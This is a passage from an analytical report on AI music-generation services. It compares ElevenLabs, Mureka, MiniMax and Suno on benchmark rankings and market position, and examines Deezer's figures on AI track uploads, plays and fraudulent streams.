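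Mureka is a more direct rival. Its V9.5 model came third for vocals, behind Suno's two models, and its V9 model tied with Suno v5.5 for first in the September instrumental ranking. Listeners prefer Mureka's songs to ElevenLabs', but press coverage that describes a contest between three companies leaves Mureka out.

ElevenLabs also faces competition from free models. The Chinese company MiniMax has released Music 3, which people can download and run themselves. Artificial Analysis gives MiniMax Music 3.0, apparently the same model, a score of 1000 for vocals, about the same as ElevenLabs' first two models and 16 points behind v2.5. Most hobbyists will not want to run a model themselves, but another company could build a cheap song app around Music 3.

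ElevenLabs' planned remix platform with Universal may eventually compete with ElevenMusic for users. Fans who mainly want to play with music they already know would have little reason to choose ElevenMusic instead. ElevenLabs describes the platform as the first of several products from its agreement with Universal.

### Songs uploaded and songs heard

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, October 2026) reported that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of new uploads, but they account for only 1–3% of the music people play on Deezer.

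Many of those plays are not from real listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used software to play songs repeatedly and collect the royalties. If 85% still applied in 2026, the genuine share would be:

1% × 15% = 0.15% of all streams

3% × 15% = 0.45% of all streams

That is about 1.5 to 4.5 plays per thousand. The true share could be higher, since 85% was the top of Deezer's range.

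Comparing uploads with plays is a little unfair to AI music. Uploads are a day's new tracks, while plays are spread over everything on the service, including decades of famous songs. Most new music by unknown people gets few plays, however they made it. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners are less likely to come across them, which presumably reduces their plays.

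According to the Chinese report on Suno's revenue, Suno also accounts for 93% of the AI-generated music on streaming services. The report gives no source or method for this figure, but a large share would not be surprising, since Suno was the only one of the three services with unlimited downloads until September. The new download limits could change Suno's share.

Deezer's figures are weaker evidence of how much people listen inside the apps. Many people make a song to amuse a friend or hear their own lyrics sung, and are happy if only a few people play it. Listening matters more for ElevenMusic, because ElevenLabs presents it as a streaming service and pays artists according to their plays. ElevenLabs has published how many artists were making music there in April, but not how many people were listening or how many songs they played.
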